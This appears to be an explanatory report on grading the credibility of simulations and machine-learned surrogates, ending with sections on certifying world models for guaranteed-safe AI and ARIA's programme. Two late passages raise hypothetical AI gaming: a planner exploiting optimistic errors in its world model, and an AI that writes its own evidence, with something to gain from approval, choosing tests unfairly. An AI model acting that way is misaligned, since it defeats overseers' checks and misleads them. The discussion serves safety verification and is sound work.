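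| Method | Runs | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity analysis | 21 to 40 | Effect of small changes around one operating point | May be wrong elsewhere |
| Morris method | 210 | Ranking of parameters over their whole range | Cannot measure interactions precisely |
| Sobol indices | 22,000 | Share of the variation due to each parameter | Costly; parameters must be independent |
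| Fast surrogate model | Depends on the simulation | Sensitivities estimated from an approximation | Only as good as the approximation |
| Granger causality and lasso regression | 1 | Statistical links between the submodels' signals | Can miss nonlinear effects |
| Ablation | Depends on the assembly | Effect of removing a component | Disconnects the remaining submodels |

If each run took ten minutes, the Morris method would need 35 hours on one computer and the Sobol indices about five months. Computing the Sobol indices would still not solve the whole problem, because sensitivity analysis measures the influence of individual parameters. A submodel can have 19 parameters that hardly matter and one that matters a lot, and there is no accepted way to combine those results into a figure for the submodel.

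Ablation comes from research on neural networks, where researchers remove some of a network's neurons to see which ones a decision depends on. It tests components directly, but removing the brakes from a vehicle simulation leaves the model of the car's motion without an input. Barbedienne and colleagues therefore suggest replacing a submodel with a simpler or degraded version. For example, engineers could replace a detailed brake model with one that assumes constant deceleration. If the stopping distance barely changed, the details of the brake model would matter little in that scenario. The result would depend on the replacement, though, and if both versions ignored wet roads, swapping them would not reveal the omission. The proposal has not yet been tried.

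When a real system exists, engineers can compare the whole assembled simulation with it, as WAK did by dropping a complete container. Barbedienne and colleagues point out that such data are often missing early in a design, or when a supplier and a carmaker cannot share them. But a manufacturer applying for approval has a working vehicle. The EU rules require tests in which the car must avoid a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 kilometres per hour, so the manufacturer could run the same tests in the toolchain and compare the stopping distances. In the braking example, this comparison would have exposed the 2.29-metre error if the test had been run in the rain. However, the rules let the manufacturer choose one or more types of validation, from separate subsystems to the integrated system, and the authority's physical tests of the complete toolchain are optional.

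## Applying maturity scores to machine-learned models, 2020 to 2026

Engineers now replace some submodels, and sometimes whole simulations, with neural networks. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes until the outputs match a set of examples. Sandia's 2007 maturity model puts any fully empirical model at level 0 for physics fidelity, so a network trained only on data scores 0 on that element, however well it predicts.

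### A warning about extrapolation

Oberkampf and colleagues had good reason to give fully empirical models a low score, because such models are unreliable outside the range of their data. Suppose a network learns the lift of a wing from tests at angles of up to 10 degrees to the oncoming air, where lift rises almost in a straight line. At about 15 degrees the air separates from the wing and the line bends. The training data contain no sign of this, so the network may continue the straight line.

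Solving equations from physics does not guarantee a good answer either. In *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) simulated the flow around a wing section, and some simulations at angles near 15 degrees failed to converge. The engineers could see this failure and left those angles out of their data, whereas a neural network returns a number for any input.

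The warning is fair, but it should be based on how far the application lies from the data, not on physics fidelity. Sandia's 2013 revision already graded that distance separately. On that sub-element, a network could reach level 3 for use within its tested conditions but only level 1 for use entirely outside them, while its physics score would be 0 in both cases. The physics score would also be 0 whether the network was trained on forty noisy measurements or on thousands of runs of a well-validated simulation. Sandia keeps its scores separate, so the 0 affects only one element. A rule that takes the lowest score, like NASA's, would keep every such network at 0 overall.

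Some models combine both approaches. A universal differential equation keeps the known equations and uses a neural network only for a missing term. Under the 2007 definitions, it would probably count as semi-empirical, which is typical of level 1.

### Sandia's adapted elements

Sandia has adapted its maturity model for scientific machine learning, in which learned models replace, correct or supplement simulations. The version below comes from two slide decks, Oldfield's *Scientific ML for National Security* (2023) and Acquesta's *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (2024).

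| 2007 element | Counterpart for a learned model | What an assessor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Data representation | Do the data represent the cases the model will meet? |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Domain awareness | Which known principles must the model respect, and does it? |
| Code verification and solution verification | Code and solution evaluation | Does the software work, and how much error did training leave? |
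| None | Interpretability and explainability | Can people understand how the model reaches its answers? |
| Model validation | Unchanged | Does the model agree with reality? |
| Uncertainty quantification | Unchanged | What is uncertain, and how much of it could more work remove? |

The 2007 report set a precedent for replacing geometry when it noted that other kinds of model need other concepts of representation. In a model of moving agents, for example, the counterpart of geometry might be the area in which the agents move.

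The list in Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* differs in having separate elements for "code correctness" and "solution explainability" but none for the numerical error in a particular solution. A team using that list could explain its network's answers well without checking whether a second training run would give the same ones.

### Data and domain knowledge

The wing study shows what evidence these elements need. Kirsch and colleagues trained a network to predict the lift and drag of the NACA 0012, a standard symmetric wing section, from the wing's angle and the flow's Reynolds number. They trained it on flow simulations at three Reynolds numbers (2, 6 and 8.95 million) and angles between −10 and 10 degrees. A designer who has to try thousands of combinations could use the network, called a surrogate, instead of running the simulation each time. Kirsch and colleagues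 drew on Sandia's maturity model but gave no scores.

Acquesta states the principle behind the data element, which is that a learned model is only as credible as its training data. A surrogate's training data are the results of another simulation, so the assessor has to examine that simulation too. Kirsch and colleagues compared results on three meshes and estimated a numerical error generally below 0.01 for the lift coefficient and 0.001 for the drag coefficient, with the largest errors near the ends of the range of angles. They also wrote a datasheet for the data, but did not study uncertainty in the simulation's inputs. A full score for data representation would therefore depend on something like a complete Sandia assessment of the original simulation.

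When the data are measurements, the main concerns are noise and coverage. Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes a project to classify signals from non-destructive tests used to monitor the nuclear stockpile. The team planned to find the signal features that best separate the classes, and to divide the uncertainty into unavoidable noise and a part that more data or a better model could reduce. This would help managers decide whether to pay for another expensive test.

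Domain awareness replaces the question of whether the equations come from physics with the question of whether the predictions respect it. The NACA 0012 is symmetric, so turning it from 5 degrees up to 5 degrees down should reverse the lift exactly and leave the drag unchanged. Engineers could test the trained network for this, or build it in. If N(α) is the network's lift at angle α, then

L(α) = [N(α) − N(−α)] / 2

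always reverses sign with the angle and gives zero lift at zero degrees. Kirsch and colleagues do not report such a check, although their relative errors in lift were largest near zero degrees, where the lift itself is very small. A network can satisfy the symmetry and still predict the wrong lift at 5 degrees, so this element cannot stand in for validation.

### Verifying a trained network

Verification normally means checking whether the software solves its equations correctly, but a neural network does not start with equations. Oldfield suggested reconsidering the term "verification" for machine learning. A year later, Acquesta argued that similar principles still apply, and called code and solution evaluation one of the hardest elements to define.

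The closest equivalent of a manufactured solution is to generate data from a known model and see whether training recovers that model. Acquesta has described such a test on an epidemic model, which moves people between susceptible, infected and recovered groups. The researchers added a network to represent quarantine, chose its weights, used it to generate artificial data, and then tried to learn the parameters from part of that data. This worked with limited data on how the epidemic developed, but failed with only the final number of recovered people, because many different epidemics lead to the same total.

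A failed test of this kind is harder to interpret than a failed mesh study. If an ordinary code converges at the wrong rate, a bug is the likely cause. If training does not recover the known weights, the code may be wrong, the data may contain too little information, or training may have stopped at a poor solution. A successful test is also limited evidence, because the artificial data came from a model of exactly the right form, and data from a real epidemic will not.

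Even correct software can produce a poorly trained network. The remaining error has three parts:

- **Approximation error:** even the best weights for a network of this size do not match the target exactly.
- **Sampling error:** the examples are too few to determine the best weights.
- **Optimisation error:** training stops before it finds the best weights for those examples.

A theorem guarantees that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. Acquesta points out that this is not sufficient in practice, because training can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the fit worse even though a better set of weights exists elsewhere. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) adapt verification and validation to scientific machine learning. They therefore include optimisation and sampling errors in solution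 verification, and want modellers to repeat training from different random seeds, which set the starting weights.

Engineers can study these errors much as they study errors from a mesh, by enlarging the network, adding examples or training for longer and measuring how the error changes. Kirsch and colleagues found that a third layer of hidden units did not improve accuracy much, and that doubling the length of training from 5,000 to 10,000 passes through the data made a negligible difference. These results suggest that neither size nor training time was the main limit on accuracy. But for most networks no theory reliably predicts how fast the error should shrink, so engineers cannot compare observed and expected rates the way Sandia's level 3 tests do.

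They also ran the network 100 times, which gave three to seven predictions at each angle. They took the gap between the average and the highest prediction as the network's uncertainty, and it was nearly always below 10 per cent. Each run apparently held out different data, so the variation reflects both the random start and the choice of examples.

If the predictions follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest of five and their mean is on average 1.16 standard deviations. For 95 per cent confidence, a designer who trains a single network needs a margin of 1.96 standard deviations, so the gap is too small. Averaging five networks reduces the required margin to 1.96/√5, or 0.88, which makes the gap slightly generous. Neither margin includes errors that all the networks learned from the same simulation.

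### Grading explanations

Sandia added explainability because machine-learning researchers often use explanations to build trust in their models. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) proposed the following levels.

| Aspect | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for using a model that people cannot interpret directly | Not required | Partial | Given | Rigorous |
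| Explanations | None | Some | Applied and assessed, for single predictions and the whole model | Comprehensively applied and assessed |
| Review | Judgement only | Informal, internal | Formal, outside the team | Outside the institution |
| Assumption that the model uses scientifically reasonable relationships | Taken on trust | Many strong assumptions | Some assumptions | No significant assumptions |

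The row on review is more specific than the 2007 table, where level 2 requires only "some peer review". Requiring a reason is also useful. The wing network has only two inputs, so an engineer could plot its predictions and might find that ordinary interpolation between the simulations works as well. Kirsch and colleagues compared several sizes of network but published no comparison with interpolation.

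The row on explanations is harder to score because an explanation only approximates the model and can be plausible but wrong. Goode and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed standards for explanations and puts little emphasis on assessing them. Their later poster, *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability* (2025), still presents the levels as a proposal and outlines plans for new ways to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

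Whether explainability belongs among the elements is also debatable. Acquesta distinguishes credibility, the technical basis of a model, from trust, the state of mind of the person who uses it, and warns that people may trust a model that is not credible. Acquesta's slides list explainability under a third heading, trustworthiness, and then include it in the credibility elements. A clear explanation can reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant feature, which is evidence about its credibility. But a decision maker who finds an explanation persuasive may trust the network more without learning more about its errors.

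### When test data resemble training data

Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on examples they kept out of training. In cross-validation, they repeat the test, holding out different examples each time. For a surrogate, the held-out examples are also simulation results, so the test measures how well the surrogate reproduces the simulation. Validation, as Sandia uses the term, compares predictions with experiments. Jakeman and colleagues insist on this distinction. It is easy to miss because machine-learning researchers also use "validation" for the data on which they tune a model.

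In the wing study, the network's typical cross-validation error in the lift coefficient was about 0.0006, less than the 0.004 by which repeated wind tunnel measurements varied. But its error against the wind tunnel data, which was below 20 per cent over most of the range, closely followed that of the original simulation, because the network had learned the simulation's errors along with its physics. At some angles the network came closer to the experiments than the simulation did, because its own small errors happened to offset part of the simulation's.

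The triangle inequality that Pilch applied to two codes also applies here:

|network − reality| ≤ |network − simulation| + |simulation − reality|

Cross-validation measures only the first term on the right. More training data can reduce that term almost to zero and leave the second untouched.

Held-out data also overstate a network's accuracy when they lie close to the training data. An angle left out of a series at random usually has neighbours on both sides, so the network only has to fill a small gap. Leaving out a whole region is a harder test. Kirsch and colleagues made predictions at a Reynolds number of 4 million, where they had run no simulations, and found them about as accurate against experiments as those at the three trained values. Their conclusion that this should hold for any prediction between training points goes beyond the evidence, because they tested only one intermediate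 Reynolds number, and lift and drag vary rather smoothly with it. The network did worse near the edges of its range, and they left predictions outside it for future work.

Choosing among many trained networks introduces a further bias. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that all have a true error of 5 per cent, and the measured errors vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The lowest measured error will be about 3.1 per cent. The remedy is a final set of test data that nobody uses until the team has chosen a network, much like the blind predictions in Sandia's level 3 for validation.

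Kirsch and colleagues also suggest correcting the network's predictions for their known bias. On the 2007 scale, a team at level 2 for physics may calibrate only a model's inputs. A network is fitted to outputs from the start, so this rule cannot separate good practice from bad. An assessor can instead check whether the team tested the corrected network on measurements not used in the correction.

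### Uncertainty and the complete record

A learned model adds sources of uncertainty to those of an ordinary simulation. For a universal differential equation, Acquesta lists the sources as the equations' parameters, the network's weights and architecture, numerical error, and the form of the model. The network may reduce uncertainty about the model's form by correcting a fault in the equations, but its weights and architecture add uncertainty.

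Kirsch and colleagues combined the numerical, experimental and run-to-run uncertainties as the square root of the sum of their squares. For a drag coefficient of about 0.01, values at the upper end of those they report would be 0.001, 0.0002 and 0.001:

√(0.001² + 0.0002² + 0.001²) ≈ 0.0014

Without the network's contribution, the result would be about 0.0010. Even the wider margins contained only some of the experimental data, which suggests that the missing input uncertainty mattered.

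Many machine-learning methods also produce their own uncertainty estimates, but *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (2026), a review, warns that these may not be well calibrated. Engineers can test them by counting how many true values fall inside the predicted intervals. If a method gives 95 per cent intervals for 200 new cases, about 190 should contain the true value. If only 160 do, the intervals are too narrow.

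An assessment of the wing network would therefore need the following evidence.

| Element | Evidence in the study | Evidence still needed for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Data representation | Datasheet; mesh study of the original simulation | Uncertainty in the simulation's inputs |
| Domain awareness | Physics learned only through the simulation results | Tests of symmetry and other known behaviour |
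| Code and solution evaluation | Different network sizes and training lengths; 100 runs | Recovery of a known function; separate effects of random start and data |
| Explainability | Plots of predictions against angle | A reason to prefer the network to simple interpolation |
| Validation | Comparison with wind tunnel data, including one untrained Reynolds number | Untouched test data, especially near the edges of the range |
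| Uncertainty quantification | Numerical, experimental and run-to-run uncertainty | Input uncertainty; a check that the intervals contain enough measurements |

### The ASME committee's framework

An ASME subcommittee, VVUQ 70, is working on a framework for learned models in general. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out four difficulties in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. The framework has to be broad enough for many fields but specific enough to help with a single model. Engineers have fitted models to data for over a century, so the subcommittee has to explain what is new about machine learning. It is unclear why learned models should need a different framework from physics-based ones. Most existing frameworks rely on experience, which may not reveal kinds of error nobody has seen before.

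Kaizer considers only models that predict physical values, and treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which engineers know more than the current data show. This avoids the problem with level 0, because a network's initial credibility depends on its data. Knowledge of physics then adds to that credibility, especially where data are lacking.

The framework starts with axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and assessors judge whether a team can reasonably demonstrate each one. Deriving the list logically may expose gaps that a list based on past mistakes would miss. But assessors still have to decide what counts as a reasonable demonstration, so two of them could agree on every axiom and disagree about whether the network is credible.

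### Grading a model, a project or an organisation

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) offers a rubric for grading a learned component inside a larger system, rather than the credibility of one model. Assessors rate the component's data, evaluation, performance after deployment and trustworthiness as high, medium or low risk. The rating after deployment covers changes in the world after training, a danger that Sandia's elements do not list separately. For example, the signals from weapon parts may change as the parts age, whereas the aerodynamics of a given wing stay the same.

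The rubric can be lenient. A low risk rating on trustworthiness requires expert-checked explanations, defences against deliberate attack and an uncertainty estimate, but a medium risk rating requires only one of the three. A component could therefore be rated medium risk with good defences and no estimate of its error.

Smith and colleagues drew partly on the technology readiness levels for machine learning that Alexander Lavin and others published in 2022. These levels track a project's progress from research to a working product. They can help a manager decide whether a network is ready for the next stage of development, but a deployed network can still be unsuitable for a new use. For example, the wing surrogate might work every day in a company's design software but fail when someone first enters an angle of 15 degrees.

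CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026), an extension of CMMI for AI, also grades organisations. It adds material on AI to all 31 CMMI practice areas and to nearly half of the individual practices. It applies to organisations that build, buy or use AI, and covers topics including data governance, staff skills, security and suppliers. An organisation could receive a high grade for managing its data well and still train a particular network on too few examples.

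| Scheme | What it assesses | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia's adapted elements | One model in one application | Levels 0 to 3 |
| ASME VVUQ 70 framework | One model that predicts physical values | A judgement on each axiom |
| Jakeman and colleagues' guidance | The work of building and testing one model | 16 recommendations, no grade |
| Smith and colleagues' rubric | A learned component in a system | High, medium or low risk |
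| Machine-learning readiness levels | A project's progress towards use | A readiness level |
| CMMI's AI extension | An organisation | A maturity appraisal |

The schemes can complement each other if users keep these differences in mind. For example, a carmaker might use an organisation's grade to shortlist suppliers, then ask for a Sandia-style assessment of the network it plans to buy.

### Trials so far

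Published trials mostly show that engineers can collect the evidence. *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning in a Manufacturing Process Application* (2021) presents a credibility framework for a model that predicts the best setting for a control variable in manufacturing a component. The model combines a purely data-based part with a physics-based adjustment. Jakeman and colleagues illustrate their recommendations with a surrogate for an ice-sheet simulation. Sandia News reports that a team tested and refined the adapted elements on a broad set of prototypes, but gives no scores or error rates.

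Kirsch, Rider and Fathi followed up the wing study with *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, in which they used a framework based on Sandia's model to choose what to assess. They covered a much wider range of conditions and compared how well the network performed near the edges of the training data and further inside. They also estimated the network's error at points they had held back, then checked the estimate. This check is especially valuable because a designer needs to know the likely error in conditions where no experiment exists.

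The evidence for CMMI's extension is weaker. CMMI Institute says that about 100 companies helped review the content, and it quotes pilot participants who expect more customer trust and better business results. One of these participants also teaches CMMI courses and belonged to the group that developed the extension. The institute gives no figures on whether the pilot organisations' AI systems improved.

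None of these exercises includes scores for the same network from two independent groups of assessors. Comparing two groups' scores should be easier for a small network than for a large physics simulation, because the second group could often retrain the network in minutes and examine the variation. It would need the original data and code, though, and *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* identifies limited access to both, along with a lack of standard benchmarks, as a problem across scientific machine learning.

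## Whether graded credibility could certify world models for AI safety

An engineer who uses a learned model of a wing still decides what to build, but some AI safety researchers want a model to determine which actions an AI system may take. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three components. A world model predicts how the AI's actions would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI satisfies the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

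The proof holds only relative to the world model, so it does not cover effects that the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the remaining risk. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps, then

P(safe) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a power-grid controller acts every four seconds, or 21,600 times a day. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 97.9 per cent for one day but only 0.04 per cent for a year. The grid might still be safe, since many errors in a model do no harm, but the proof would no longer show that it is.

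### A ladder of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues sort the ways of obtaining a world model into ranked levels. Some levels use probabilistic causal models, which specify what influences what, and with what probability. The last column of the table below adds the questions that an assessor used to Sandia's scale would still ask.

| Level | World model | Remaining question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | What are the assumptions? |
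| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | How well does it predict the effects of untried actions? |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed | Are those human models accurate? |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | How do the predictions compare with measurements? |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws | Are the starting conditions right? |
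| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Is it the right specification? |

The ladder ranks each approach by the safety it would provide "if successfully implemented", whereas Sandia's scale grades the evidence that a particular implementation has succeeded. A level 1 simulator could have been compared with the real system thousands of times, while experts could audit a level 3 model without comparing it with any measurements. Even a level 4 model requires data. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a perfect model of physics cannot predict whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

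Some models fit the levels badly. The paper puts models that engineers write by hand, such as epidemic simulators, at level 4 or 5. But level 4 models are derived from the laws of physics, and epidemic simulators are not, while level 5 has no world model. By the written definitions, an audited epidemic model belongs at level 3.

The proposal has separate scales for the specification and the verifier, and allows one system to use a stronger model for its sensors than for the people around it. This resembles Sandia's separate elements, except that the proposal has only one scale for everything about the world model.

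### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024, with David Dalrymple as the first programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. The agency cancelled a planned phase of specialised machine learning in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway.

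ARIA moved the £18 million for that phase into mathematical tools. It also dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through such verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme ends in 2027.

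The new focus makes the world model easier to build. A proof about software needs a model of the program, the processor and the attacker, and people designed the first two. A proof about a grid also needs measurements of equipment, weather and demand. ARIA still funds work on world models in general, and its *Funded projects* lists active teams developing languages for writing them. The thesis calls for tools that help people find hidden assumptions in a model. It does not set out how much evidence a model needs before anyone relies on it, which a graded scale could help to decide.

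### Is the model now the weaker link?

Machine-checked proof advanced greatly in 2026, and AI systems can now find long proofs. A small program checks every step, so users do not have to trust the AI that wrote them. Ammann concludes that trust now "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) similarly concludes that if a world model written as code reproduces the declared rules exactly, any remaining error must lie in the rules or in how the system perceives its surroundings.

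A better prover adds no information about the world. For example, when a power station fails, the grid's frequency begins to fall at a rate of

df/dt = −f₀ ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power and E the energy stored in the spinning generators. If a 50-hertz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1 gigawatt, the frequency falls by 0.125 hertz per second. Ignoring help from other generators, it takes 4 seconds to reach 49.5 hertz. A controller that makes up the lost power within 3.5 seconds is therefore provably able to stay above that limit. But if the grid really stores only 150 gigawatt-seconds, the frequency gets there in 3 seconds. The proof is still correct, and the controller acts too late.

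However, Ammann warns that proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. ARIA hopes to train "neural certificates" instead, which are mathematical objects that imply stability and are much easier to check than to find. The specification can also be as weak as the model. For example, a controller could meet a requirement to keep the frequency above 49.5 hertz by cutting off power to a hospital.

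Better provers may improve the models. Engineers often sacrifice some accuracy by simplifying a model to make verification manageable. A stronger prover lets them keep more detail, but they still have to show that the detail is right. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and notes that they are hard to build. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) finds no accepted way to certify in advance that a neural network's prediction is valid for a particular question, although such certificates were standard for classical linear models. The argument that the model is the weaker link therefore holds for software and simple controllers, but for neural controllers both the proof and the model are weak.

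### Testing learned world models

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graded scale for learned world models that generate video of imagined roads, which developers use to test driving software. At L0 the video merely looks realistic, and at L1 it responds to the driver's actions. L2 requires developers to declare under what conditions and for how long the responses are valid, and the model must refuse cases outside those limits. L3 requires a way to distinguish the simulator's failures from those of the driving software. L4 requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes.

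They tried parts of the lower levels on two models, using 400 clips and eight manoeuvres.

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Clips that followed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest run with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

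Vista's video was slightly more realistic, but Epona followed commands better. Epona also did better on another measure of realism, based on the paths of the cars, and two models are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the last row shows why a single impression of quality is not enough. A car braking at 7.5 metres per second squared from 15 metres per second takes 2 seconds to stop, so Vista would exceed its limit before then.

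Even L4 would not be enough for certification. Suppose three driving programs crash in 2, 4 and 8 per cent of real tests, and the simulator predicts 1, 2 and 4 per cent. The predictions correlate perfectly with the real results, but each is half the real crash rate. Oefinger and colleagues present the ladder as an initial proposal and have not yet tested whether its levels are sufficient or in the right order.

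### What Sandia's scale could contribute

A certifier could borrow four features from Sandia's scale: separate elements, required levels beside assessed ones, caps, and independent review. Separate elements would have shown both Vista's realism and its poor response to commands. Setting required levels before the assessment would make it harder to approve a model merely because its developers had done their best. For a learned model, the certifier could use Sandia's adapted elements but would need to add at least two more.

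One is action coverage, which is whether the tests include the kinds of action the AI will choose. Oefinger and colleagues explain that world models usually learn from records of human behavior, such as driving. An AI may choose actions that people rarely or never took, and the records give little indication of what would happen next.

The other is independence. In their survey of the field, *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that a model used to evaluate an AI has to be sufficiently independent of it. If both learned from the same data, they may share a blind spot.

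A cap could link the new elements to the old ones. For instance, the scores for validation and uncertainty could be limited to one level above the score for action coverage. This is stricter than Sandia's cap, which allows two levels. The certifier should also record the scores before the cap is applied.

### A power-grid controller

The following illustrative scores describe a world model for a neural network that controls batteries to keep one grid's frequency stable.

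| Element | Likely evidence | Assessed | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | All large generators, lines and batteries; rooftop solar panels combined into one source | 2 | 2 |
| Physical basis | Circuit laws and equations of motion; demand fitted to records | 2 | 2 |
| Code verification | Known solutions for all important features | 3 | 3 |
| Solution verification | Small numerical errors for most quantities | 2 | 3 |
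| Validation | Accurate measurements of the model's error in many disturbances it had not seen | 2 (3 before the cap) | 3 |
| Uncertainty | Ranges for stored energy and demand; some combinations of faults missing | 2 | 3 |
| Action coverage | Mostly actions that human operators took | 1 | 3 |
| Independence | Outside engineers reviewed the data but did not rerun the model | 2 | 3 |

Action coverage has the largest shortfall and also limits the validation score. The developers could improve both by letting the network control one battery at a time, with operators ready to intervene, and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

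The model can be inexact as long as its range of possible outcomes always includes the real one. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a model a "sound overapproximation" and makes it the aim. If engineers know that the grid stores between 120 and 250 gigawatt-seconds, the verifier can require safety for every value in that range. At 120, the frequency reaches the limit in 2.4 seconds, so the controller must act faster than that. The guarantee then depends on the evidence for the lower bound of 120, and the uncertainty score should reflect that evidence.

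### An assistant that talks to people

If an AI assistant advises millions of people and its specification forbids exploiting their psychological weaknesses, a certifier would probably require level 3 throughout.

| Element | Main difficulty | Plausible score |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | No agreed list of the mental states that matter | 0 |
| Causal basis | Models fitted to past behaviour | 0 |
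| Code verification | Ordinary software tests still apply | 2 |
| Solution verification | Repeated training gives varying answers | 1 |
| Validation | Short experiments on volunteers | 1 |
| Uncertainty | People change, partly because of the assistant | 0 |
| Action coverage | An almost unlimited number of possible messages | 0 |
| Independence | Outside psychologists can run their own studies | 2 |

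Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier has to check. This can work for movement. A pedestrian who can run at 8 metres per second will be within 12 metres of the starting point after 1.5 seconds, so a car can stay out of that circle. On a busy street the car might never move, so its designers would have to assume that most people do not run into traffic, and they would need evidence for that assumption. The problem is worse for conversation. If the model allows every reaction a person might have to a message, some reactions will be harmful, so the verifier could not approve sending any message.

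One commenter on Ammann's reply, who attended the workshop where participants drafted the original paper, complains that advocates call the approach feasible with well-understood, closed domains in mind, but cite current or near-future AI to argue that it is needed. The two profiles support this complaint. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, answers that engineers can often design around a hard modelling problem. For example, a DNA synthesiser could make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved, so no verifier would have to predict which sequences are dangerous. This works when people can list the safe options in advance, but nobody can do that for useful conversation.

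### When the AI exploits errors in the model

Wang and colleagues warn that when an AI plans with a world model, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Sandia's engineers did not have this problem with a falling container, because the container does not choose how to land.

Suppose a controller compares 1,000 actions, none of which would leave the grid any safety margin. If the model's errors in the margin are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 hertz, the best-looking action will appear to leave about 0.32 hertz of margin. The average error found in validation therefore understates the error in the action the AI selects.

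Overapproximation is the best answer in principle. If the verifier considers the worst outcome in the range, the AI gains no advantage from an optimistic prediction. But the range may omit an effect that nobody thought of, and a capable AI might find an action that triggers it. A certifier can reduce this danger by running the AI's own search and testing the best-looking actions against reality. Level 3 for action coverage should require such tests.

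Limiting the available actions also helps. A controller that can only charge and discharge batteries has far fewer ways to exploit an error than an agent that can write software and send messages.

### Experiments that nobody can run

Researchers will not black out a country to validate a model of its power grid. Simulation has always had this problem, and Oberkampf and colleagues consider the ability to assess safety in conditions that nobody can test one of its main benefits. Jakeman and colleagues describe how less evidence is available as a model moves from simple test problems to its real application. In their example, researchers validate an ice-sheet model against changes over the past decade and then use it to forecast a glacier's mass in 2100.

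Engineers can partly compensate by testing components, using a small isolated grid and learning from accidental failures. If even this is impossible, the score should stay low and the AI should have less authority, for instance by advising the operators instead of controlling the batteries itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so where such an AI is possible, an accurate world model should be possible too. This does not quite follow, because a safety model has to cover every route to harm, while an attacker needs to be right about only one. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people cannot check. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them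 explicit.

### From a level to an error bound

The formula for a guarantee requires a value of ε, which a maturity score such as "level 2" does not provide. A certifier should not invent a conversion from scores to ε, because nobody has shown that simulations with higher maturity scores have smaller errors.

Testing can put an upper limit on a model's error rate, but a very low limit takes many tests. If a model passes N independent tests without an error, the 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/N. Showing that ε is below one in a million would therefore take about three million tests. Dalrymple and colleagues are a little optimistic when they suggest that a car that has driven a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. A car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without one.

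Other methods need fewer tests but make stronger assumptions. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to calculate intervals that will contain the true value at a chosen rate, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. *Reduced-Order Models* points out that this guarantee is weakest when an unfamiliar action changes the conditions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that engineers can analyse formally, and cites research in which the error from simplifying the environment can be measured.

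Grades can still help by recording how well the evidence supports a bound. The proof would use the numerical bound, and the certifier would use the grades to decide whether to accept that bound. For example, the certifier should give little weight to a bound of one in a million from a team with no evidence of action coverage.

### Evidence that an AI has written

ARIA expects fleets of AI agents to write models, specifications and proofs far faster than people can read them. A small checker can confirm the proofs, but it cannot confirm that a measurement is genuine or that the AI chose the tests fairly. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* criticised existing schemes for relying on what developers report about their own work. This problem is worse if the reporter is an AI with something to gain from approval. Ammann acknowledges that how much help people can safely take from AI depends on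 how aligned and reliable it is.

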